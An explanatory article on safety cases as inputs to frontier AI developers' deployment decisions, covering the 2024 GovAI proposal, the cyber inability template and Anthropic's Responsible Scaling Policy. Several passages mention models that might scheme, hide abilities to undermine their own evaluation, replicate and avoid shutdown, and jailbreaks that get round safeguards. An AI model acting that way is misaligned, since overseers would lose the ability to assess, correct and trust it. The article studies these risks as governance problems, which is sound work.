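# Safety cases as inputs to frontier AI developers' own deployment decisions: the 2024 proposals and what became of them

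## What a safety case is and who uses it to decide

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear operators, defence contractors and railway companies have written safety cases for decades, usually before a decision that is expensive to reverse, such as building a plant or bringing an aircraft into service. In 2024, researchers, AI companies and a British government institute took up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Much of the interest was in a use that needs no regulator, in which a developer would write a safety case for its own leadership to draw on when deciding whether to train a model, use it internally or release it.

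*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other hazardous industries then relied mostly on complying with design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without examining whether its plant as a whole was safe. Under a safety case regime, the firm itself has to answer that question in writing. The record since then is mixed. An inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found the aircraft's safety case badly deficient, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does.

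### The four parts

Most AI authors define a safety case in wording that comes from the British military. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the ministry writes into its contracts, requires contractors to provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) cited the same standard in *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out its plans for research on safety cases for AI.

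Buhl and colleagues divide the definition of a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system, the setting and the conditions for which the argument holds. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough, such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a fatal accident. The argument is the chain of claims leading to the conclusion that the system meets those objectives. The evidence is whatever supports the claims, such as test results, calculations, operating records and expert judgement.

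Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives an example of a claim in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors who assess such documents. The claim is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier against the release of fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The scope would be a named reactor, under those conditions, for a stated period. The objective comes from British law, which requires the operator to keep radiation exposure within legal limits and reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The argument might be that fission products stay inside the fuel as long as its metal cladding is intact, that the cladding stays intact below a certain temperature, and that no anticipated fault heats it above that temperature. The operator must support each step with evidence, which could include engineering calculations,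 validation reports for the computer code used in them, experimental results and experience from similar reactors.

Without the middle part, a reader would have the calculations but couldn't tell whether together they rule out a release. That part is the main difference between a safety case and a collection of test results. A list of passed tests doesn't show whether anyone tested for the faults that matter. A completed checklist shows that engineers followed a procedure, but not that the procedure was good enough. According to Buhl and colleagues, "we tested the system with the best available techniques" describes the process, "the design meets the standard" describes the product, and neither amounts to a safety case until the developer explains why it means the risk is acceptable.

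A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its reader assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. Inconclusive tests for a dangerous behaviour favour release in a review that lets the developer go ahead unless somebody demonstrates a hazard, but in a safety case they leave a gap that the developer has to fill before release. The burden remains after the system is approved. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the procedure its project teams follow, staff should keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life, and they may have to take the system out of service if new evidence undermines the case badly enough.

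In older industries, operators develop the safety case along with the system. ONR expects a nuclear operator to have an adequate case before moving from each stage to the next, from early design through construction and operation to decommissioning, and to review it fully at least every ten years unless it can justify a longer gap. Frontier AI proposals have concentrated on deployment, and Feakins and colleagues object to this. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one item in the argument for safety. If an AI developer starts writing its case after it has trained the model, the case can inform the release decision but comes too late to change how the model was trained.

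### Writing, reviewing, deciding

According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer typically writes the safety case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The organisation that builds or runs the system nearly always writes the case, because it knows the system best. The reviewer and the decision-maker can be inside or outside that organisation, and sometimes one body does both jobs. These arrangements vary a good deal between established industries.

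In British nuclear power, an outside regulator has the final say. Nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant with a competent organisation and a suitable site can obtain a licence well before construction. But before pouring the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, the operator needs a pre-construction safety report to justify the work and, where ONR has specified it, ONR's permission. Even in this regime, the safety case is mainly for the operator. ONR calls the operator the case's "owner and prime user" and wants it written to meet the operator's needs, clearly enough for an independent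 reviewer to follow.

In defence procurement the customer decides. A contractor may write the case, but under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard only an "accountable person" can judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. At project milestones, a safety committee and the independent auditor, if the project has one, review a report summarising the case. The project member with delegated responsibility for safety then authorises it. A Duty Holder, usually someone in the front-line command that will operate the equipment, decides whether to use it. Even if the safety case validly concludes that the system is not safe enough, the Duty Holder may decide to use it anyway. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure, the decision goes up to two-star level, roughly that of a major-general. The people who accept the risk must record in writing the circumstances and their reason,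 such as overriding military necessity.

Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to what the AI proposals described. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, decided when its vehicles could operate without a human driver. Waymo's own staff wrote the safety analysis, reviewed it and made the decision, with serious safety questions going to a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Waymo delayed a new step if its analysis had not established readiness, and approved the step once it judged that the system was ready and created no unreasonable risk.

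That arrangement never gave companies complete freedom, since California requires permits for testing and deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Applicants must now submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports, and must log at least 50,000 test miles at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The rules apply to all manufacturers of self-driving vehicles, not just the newly admitted truck makers, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). At least in California, then, the DMV now reads the safety case too, though the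 company still chooses when it is ready to apply.

### Safety frameworks and the position in 2024

By the time the safety case proposals appeared, several frontier AI developers had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks from all their frontier models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found much the same elements in each. The company lists the harms it is worried about, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that replicate on their own and the automation of AI research. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, and promises to test whether its models are close to them. As a model approaches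 a threshold, the company has to tighten its protections, for example by guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) more closely against theft.

A framework covers every frontier model that a company builds, whereas a safety case concerns one system and requires the company to prove more. A developer can follow its framework to the letter by running the prescribed tests and finding that the model falls below every threshold. For Buhl and colleagues, that finding could be the central argument of a safety case, but the developer would also have to justify the framework, including why the thresholds are set where they are and why a model just below them is safe enough to release. They give a sample objective that defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths. If a model fails a test of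 bioweapons knowledge, that result does not by itself show that the risk is below this level, so the developer would have to explain how the one supports the other.

They also thought safety cases could make frameworks usefully looser. Nobody in 2024 knew which safeguards a much more capable model would need, so a company that wrote detailed safeguards into its policy risked committing itself to the wrong ones. If the framework required a safety case, it could set a broad standard, such as safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and the developer would argue that each model met it. But an outsider can check a specific promise far more easily than a judgement of sufficiency, so the reviewer's judgement matters more than it would if they were only checking whether the developer had kept specific promises.

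Safety frameworks became close to an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's press release from the opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By October 2024, when Buhl and colleagues wrote, four companies had one: the three that METR compared and Magic, a start-up building AI for programming.

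The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary and leave the judgments about risk to the signatories. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments where appropriate. They agree to develop and deploy a model further only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it at all. The wording on outside scrutiny is weaker, since signatories need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in assessing their models. The commitments do not ask for a safety case, so a company could meet them with a policy and a set of test results, without writing down why the results make a particular release acceptable.

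No regulator in the United States or the United Kingdom had the role for frontier models that ONR has for reactors, so developers did not need approval before a release. American developers had some duties to report to the federal government under a 2023 executive order, and the European Union had adopted a law that would oblige developers to manage the risks from their systems. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's release and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Until then, each company decided for itself whether to release a model and whether to support that decision with a safety argument. UK AISI pointed out that two of the four published frameworks already made some room for such arguments. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of the rules for more dangerous future models,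 and Google DeepMind had listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its levels of deployment safeguards. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

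## The Centre for the Governance of AI's proposal: a safety case for senior management

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed that frontier AI developers write safety cases for their own senior management. They also wanted governments to use safety cases. A regulator could request them only to stay informed, or could use them to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk. Buhl and colleagues thought this suited a fast-moving industry with a few well-funded firms. Their account of self-regulation covers what a company can do through its own policies and voluntary commitments before any regulator asks.

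"Safety cases for frontier AI" describes three ways a company could use a safety case. Senior management could use it as a key input when judging whether starting a training run or deploying a model would pose an unacceptable risk. The development team could use it throughout a system's life to assess how safe the system is and which safeguards it still lacks. The company could also show it to governments, users and the firms that build products on its models, to give them grounds for trust. According to the paper, many aerospace and self-driving car companies use safety cases in all three ways. These uses can conflict, because management needs to see the weakest points in the argument, which the company would least like to show a customer.

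To manage risk over a system's life, Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case when they plan a training run, so that they can find its weaknesses and choose safeguards to address them, such as filtering the training data. This partly answers the complaint that AI developers begin their safety cases too late to influence training. After release, developers would keep checking the case against how the model performs in use. If the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, for example, they would track the actual rate. They would also revisit the case when somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards.

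### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

For a go/no-go decision, such as whether to release a model, Buhl and colleagues sketch a three-step process. A designated team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and leadership reads it and decides. Buhl and colleagues say different parts of the company should create, review and stress-test the case, and suggest dividing the work according to the Three Lines Model, which many industries use to allocate responsibility for risk.

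*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), by one of the proposal's five authors, had already described how AI companies could adopt the three lines approach. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the systems and manage their risks from day to day. The second is risk management, legal and compliance staff, who support the builders and challenge their work. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, assesses the other two lines and reports to the board of directors. If a company divided safety case work this way, people close to the model would write the case, a risk team would review it and internal auditors would check whether the review was thorough. The board could then hear about weaknesses from the auditors, without depending on the executives who made the decision.

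In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk, only some evidence that internal audit helps. He also reports the criticism that reviewers may see only what the people they are reviewing choose to show them, and this criticism applies directly to safety cases.

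In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did have internal auditors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may have auditors its framework doesn't mention.

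Buhl and colleagues point out that an ethics board would be more independent than an internal safety team but would have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models. Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by reproducing a particular test, reviewing the whole case for the board, or supplying evidence such as an audit of the company's governance. Buhl and colleagues regard outside involvement as a goal for a mature system and don't want companies to wait for it. Outside researchers have since tried reviewing a whole case, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. They had limited engagement with the company, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

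### What the case adds to a safety framework

Buhl and colleagues describe three uses for a safety case. It can justify a company's safety framework, let the framework set broader standards, and, more simply, record that the developer followed the framework's rules for a particular model. Justifying the framework is by far the hardest, because the developer has to defend its list of dangerous abilities and its thresholds, and show that the list leaves out nothing important.

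Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who also co-wrote the October paper, had described a way to produce such a justification a few months earlier in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The evidence for each step could come from expert judgement, forecasting or uplift studies, which are experiments on how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Buhl and colleagues call these techniques relatively early-stage.

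Published frameworks still lacked this justification at the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring half marks for explaining how its security levels related to particular threats. A company could still supply the missing reasoning in the safety case for an individual model, but it would have to develop almost all of it from scratch.

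### The illustrative case

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model to show what one might contain. They don't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

The model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The developer trained it on web text using 10²⁶ computing operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, and then tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can send it requests, but the developer keeps the model on its own servers. A second AI system checks for breaches of the usage policy and flags them to a member of staff.

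The case also expires once the model exceeds the developer's allowances for later improvement, and the developer must then prepare a new one. Users often get more out of a model after release by finding better prompts or building scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and carry out longer tasks. The imaginary developer allows for a year of such improvements and for further training with 10% of the original compute, or 10²⁵ operations. The training allowance is generous, given that the European Union's AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if its entire training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Koessler and colleagues note.

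With a buffer, a model must score below the threshold by more than its score is forecast to rise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sets the threshold at 60% on a test of hacking skill. It forecasts that a year of better prompting and scaffolding would add 15 percentage points, and the extra training another 10. The model would then have to score below 35% at release. If the forecast is too low, the conclusion could be wrong even though every test result in the case was accurate.

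The sketch's objective is a yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This number is only an example, and limits in other industries vary widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the figure at 10⁻⁹. The sketch's limit is therefore a thousand times stricter than the British one and a hundred times looser than the Swiss one.

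A developer that wrote separate cases for separate dangers would also have to divide the limit among them. The American aerospace industry once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. By the same logic, a developer with separate cases for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control could allow each only about a third of 10⁻⁷.

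To show that the model meets the objective, the developer makes an inability argument, one of four types discussed in the paper. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried, and breaks this claim down into a series of red lines that the model doesn't cross. The argument has to hold without any safeguards, so it can't rely on the system that watches for misuse. The evidence includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, a record of the experts who helped to set the red lines, and the test results together with the script that produced them. The developer adds a report from external red-teamers and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release, which supports the buffer.

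### Why a test can't show a risk of one in ten million

None of that evidence measures a yearly probability of mass death. The most direct way to show that a failure is rare is to run many trials without seeing one. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is below some limit, a tester needs enough successes in a row that the chance of seeing them would be only 1% if *p* were at the limit. The number of trials required is roughly 4.6 divided by the limit. For a limit of one in a million, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million tests. A limit of one in ten million would take about 46 million.

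A developer might manage that many automated trials, but a capability test measures something else. It shows whether a model can do a task, whereas the yearly risk also depends on how many people try to cause a catastrophe, whether they use this model, and how much it improves their chances. A rough formula for the risk that the model adds is:

attacks attempted per year × share of attackers who use the model × increase in their chance of success

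If there were one serious attempt every ten years and half of all attackers used the model, keeping the added risk below 10⁻⁷ would mean the model could raise an attacker's chance of success by less than two in a million. No experiment with human volunteers could detect a difference that small. The frequency of attempts and the share of attackers who would use the model are almost as hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

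Early safety cases would therefore rest on substitutes for direct estimates of risk. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to begin with broad objectives stated in words, or with capability thresholds, and to move towards direct estimates as methods improve. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommended that a company use a limit on risk to help set its capability thresholds, then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. Thresholds make testing feasible, but the experts who set them must judge whether they are low enough, and test results can't confirm that judgement.

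Developers had made little progress towards numerical objectives by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks stated both the probability and the severity of harm the company would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building models that estimate risk numerically from evidence such as capability tests, and applies them to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

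### A fuller example: the cyber inability template

In November 2024, two of the October paper's authors worked with colleagues from their own institute and the UK AI Safety Institute to develop an inability argument in much more detail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers cyberattacks and sets no numerical limit on risk. They wrote that connecting test results to such a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

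The developer first lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical background but no real expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest routes, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then chooses tasks to stand in for the real activity, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If the model doesn't raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that it can set this route aside.

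Each step needs its own support. The developer has to show that the exercises resemble real attacks, and it needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. It also has to show that, to bring out what the model can do, its evaluators gave it tools, refined the prompts and trained it further until extra effort brought little improvement.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. A hostile state might have better data for training the model than the evaluators had. Entirely new kinds of attack are hard to test for, so the developer would rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a company would have strong incentives not to use that plan.

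Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a reader could be in a small, seven-component part of this template. If the conclusion needs all seven components, and each could be wrong independently of the others, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They thought it would be very hard to reach that level for claims about uncertain future events, and expected a complete case to be harder still. Several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

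Even 95% confidence in the argument would be far too low for a limit of 10⁻⁷. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is one in 100,000 per year. That possibility alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall probability, five times the limit. A developer that took the number in the illustrative case literally would need to worry more about the chance that its own reasoning was mistaken than about the model's test scores.

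### The recommendations and the warning

Buhl and colleagues nevertheless want developers to start producing safety cases with their next generation of models. The first cases could simply spell out the arguments already implicit in safety frameworks and in model cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and limits. Buhl and colleagues also recommend that developers hire and assign people to write and review cases, update the cases after release, and work with the rest of the industry on common methods. They want developers to share the cases with governments and consider giving redacted versions to outside researchers and the public.

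The strongest recommendation is that developers commit not to deploy future generations of AI systems until a safety case has passed internal review. The authors suggest that companies consider making this commitment for the next generation, since its abilities and risks are uncertain. The commitment would give reviewers a good deal of power, because while it stood, leadership couldn't release a model whose case had failed, though it could still turn down one that had passed. But the reviewers would remain company employees, and the company could withdraw the commitment because it is voluntary.

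The same paper warns decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. It predicts that early cases will be somewhat experimental and advises caution until reviewers have enough expertise. The warning still applies to the methods, at least: in April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus in the field. It therefore seems odd to make a release depend on a safety case that decision-makers shouldn't yet rely on.

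Buhl and colleagues answer in part that developers will improve the methods only by writing safety cases, and that reviewers will learn only by reviewing them. They propose that review bodies start by giving advice and take on decision-making powers later. Their answer is stricter for models with seriously dangerous abilities. A developer can't use an inability argument for a model that plainly has the ability, and nobody in 2024 knew how to show reliably that such a model was safe for other reasons. They conclude that a developer that can't make an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous system shouldn't deploy it. They find it hard to imagine that people could have good reason to think a system safe but be unable to write the reasons down.

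The warning and the recommendation are compatible if a company treats the lack of a persuasive safety case as a reason to stop, but does not fully trust a persuasive one. However, the strict rule applies only to models that the company has recognised as dangerous, and it would recognise them using the same immature tests and thresholds that prompted the warning. If the evaluators miss a dangerous ability, the company will accept an inability argument and not ask for a stronger one. A wider buffer makes that mistake less likely, but also holds back some safe models.

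*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which proposes building safety cases into companies' frameworks, raises a more practical objection. If safety cases can't provide enough confidence within a reasonable time, a commitment that depends on them could hold up development and deployment, or companies might ignore it. The paper suggests, as one remedy, adding safety cases to frameworks only after developers have published their first ones. No company had published a comprehensive safety case by January 2025. Buhl and colleagues would accept the delay for a dangerous system, since their rule is meant to hold such systems back. Self-regulation provides no remedy if a company ignores its own commitment, but they also advise governments to consider using safety cases to check whether developers comply with the law.

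## Anthropic's affirmative case, from the 2023 policy to the October 2024 revision

Anthropic wrote a commitment of this kind into its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, a year before Buhl and colleagues recommended one. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a model but couldn't meet the safety requirements for it. For the most dangerous models it could then foresee, it expected to need an "affirmative case", an argument it must make before treating a risk as acceptable. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the idea to every model that needed full testing, but set a much lower standard for the argument.

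### The 2023 sketch

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. In 2023 it placed Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but not ones strong enough to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic wrote rules for those two levels only and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

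Anthropic relied on tests for the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Its draft autonomy test had five tasks, including adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic wanted the test to give an early warning, and it probably would have. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on each task only one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing any given task (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65) and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five.

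Anthropic doubted that tests would be enough at ASL-4. It guessed that a model at this level would be the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons, be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world, or greatly speed up a malicious AI programme. Such a model might be able to undermine its own evaluation. A low score could then mean that the model lacked an ability or was hiding it, and more tests of the same kind might not show which.

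The sketch of the ASL-4 rules therefore included research that nobody had yet done. Anthropic wanted to make an affirmative case that its models wouldn't, of their own accord, strategically undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. This would require enough progress in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), alignment training (training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and evaluation. External audits would help verify the protections. Anthropic called its ideas about higher levels speculative, and acknowledged that in 2023 it was generally impossible to give affirmative evidence that a model was safe.

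That autumn Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about the policy at the AI Safety Summit in Britain and described a stricter requirement than the policy did. He said ASL-4 would probably require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model" to make the affirmative case. Amodei thus made interpretability the basis of the argument, while the policy had listed it as one of three fields that had to advance.

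One online commenter on the speech pointed out that the phrase could describe two very different situations. A developer might understand its system well enough to offer something close to a formal guarantee, or it might justify scaling up by reporting that red-teamers had failed to break the system with known techniques. Amodei's sentence fits the first reading. The same commenter agreed with a scorecard's finding that the 2023 policy placed no burden of proof on the developer. This was largely right for the models of the time, since Anthropic could keep training and releasing them until a test showed a warning sign.

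### Three arguments in the October 2024 policy

Anthropic replaced the policy on 15 October 2024. The company said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that safety case methods had inspired its new way of assessing models and safeguards. An ASL now meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the AI research and development threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

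The policy contains three separate arguments, and Anthropic uses the term "affirmative case" for all of them.

| Argument | What Anthropic has to show | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Report | The model is far enough below a capability threshold | Anthropic treats the model as having passed the threshold |
| Safeguards Report | Its protections meet the standard that the threshold calls for | Anthropic restricts deployment and further scaling |
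| Misalignment case | Still to be specified in 2024, but concerned with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals | Not specified |

The Capability Report is an inability argument of the kind Buhl and colleagues sketched in the same month. It requires only test results and an explanation of why they can be trusted, not insight into a model's internal workings. The Safeguards Report covers a model that may well be dangerous, but it addresses only what attackers could do with the model or its weights. Only the misalignment case addresses what a model might do of its own accord, which was the subject of the 2023 sketch. That case was by far the least developed of the three in 2024.

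### Following a model through the procedure

When Anthropic trains a new model, its staff first do a quick check of whether it is "notably more capable" than the last model they fully assessed. The main measure is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A fourfold increase triggers a full assessment. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods two and a half times as efficient would have five times the effective compute, so it would need a full assessment.

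A model with only three times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model wouldn't need further testing yet. If Anthropic then trained another model with three times the effective compute of that one, it would need testing, because the comparison is always with the last fully assessed model and the total increase would be ninefold. A full assessment is also due after six months of improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. Anthropic counts these improvements in months because it has no good way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can order an assessment at any time.

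Anthropic aims to finish the assessment and make its decision within about a month. For each threshold, staff must make a four-part case, which for the weapons threshold would go roughly as follows.

They map the threats by working out who might use the model to build a weapon, what route the attacker would take, and which skills the attacker would need from the model. They must also make a compelling case that they haven't left out any route that carries substantial risk.

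They then run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks those skills. They have to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's abilities and not a badly designed test. This is hard for many tests, since researchers often can't say why a model produces a particular answer.

Anthropic's staff also have to show that a determined attacker couldn't get much more out of the model than they did in testing. Anthropic assumes that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

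Finally, they forecast how much the scores might rise before the next full assessment through further training and better techniques. These forecasts are informal, and Anthropic says the research doesn't yet support anything more reliable.

For the weapons threshold, Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Without a fixed date, each new model might look harmless because rival models already offered the same help. Anthropic admits that the comparison is hard to make, and it gets harder each year, as fewer people can be tested who have never worked with a capable model.

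If the model fails at several steps that every route to a weapon requires, the red-teamers can't improve its results much, and the forecasters expect little change in the next six months, the staff write a Capability Report. In it, they set out this evidence, argue that the model is far enough below the threshold, and recommend how to deploy it.

The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the argument is good enough and settle any questions about deployment. In October 2024 these were Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, who had just taken over as Responsible Scaling Officer from the chief technology officer. Both people judging the argument were therefore also running the company seeking approval for its product.

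If the executives decide to deploy, they must share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Amodei had described the Trust as a panel of experts with no financial stake in Anthropic. The policy doesn't require the consent of either body. A board can ordinarily overrule a chief executive, so early notice gives the directors a chance to stop a release, but they have to raise any objection themselves.

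Buhl and colleagues wanted an internal review team to approve a safety case before leadership saw it. Anthropic instead promises to seek feedback on each report from internal teams and outside experts, mainly to improve its methods for next time. When the stakes are high, the two executives will "likely" seek feedback before they decide. Ordinary staff see a summary of the report, and a smaller group sees an almost complete version. Anthropic also publishes a summary after the model is released.

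### When the argument fails

Suppose the model does well on a step that experts regard as one of the hardest, and nobody can tell whether it would help a real attacker or has only learned to give plausible answers. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but Anthropic must still act as though it had passed the threshold, because the staff couldn't show that it hadn't.

This default is the biggest change from the 2023 policy, under which a model with an unclear result would have stayed at ASL-2 unless it reached the pass mark. It places the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Anthropic expected that the default might matter for a long time, because there could be a substantial period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards under this default, in May 2025.

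If the company can't make the required showing, it must raise its protections to ASL-3 and, in parallel, run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. In October 2024 Anthropic hadn't yet written the ASL-4 thresholds, so the follow-up assessment had no standard to apply. Anthropic promised to add the thresholds, and to assess any model past an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it.

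The Safeguards Report argues that the upgrade is sufficient. To show that the deployed model is protected against misuse, Anthropic has to map the ways somebody could abuse it and build several layers of defence. Red-teamers with realistic resources must be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. The company must also show that it would find and fix new jailbreaks before they made much difference, and it must say in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Further requirements cover trusted users who get a version with fewer safeguards, and models that run on a partner's systems.

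The report on security makes a similar argument about theft of the model's weights. The ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out governments that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with similar resources, because the follow-up assessment should confirm that the model wouldn't make those attackers much more dangerous. The Safeguards Report therefore rests partly on a second inability argument. If the follow-up assessment is wrong, the security measures may work as designed and still fail to stop attackers whom the model would make much more dangerous.

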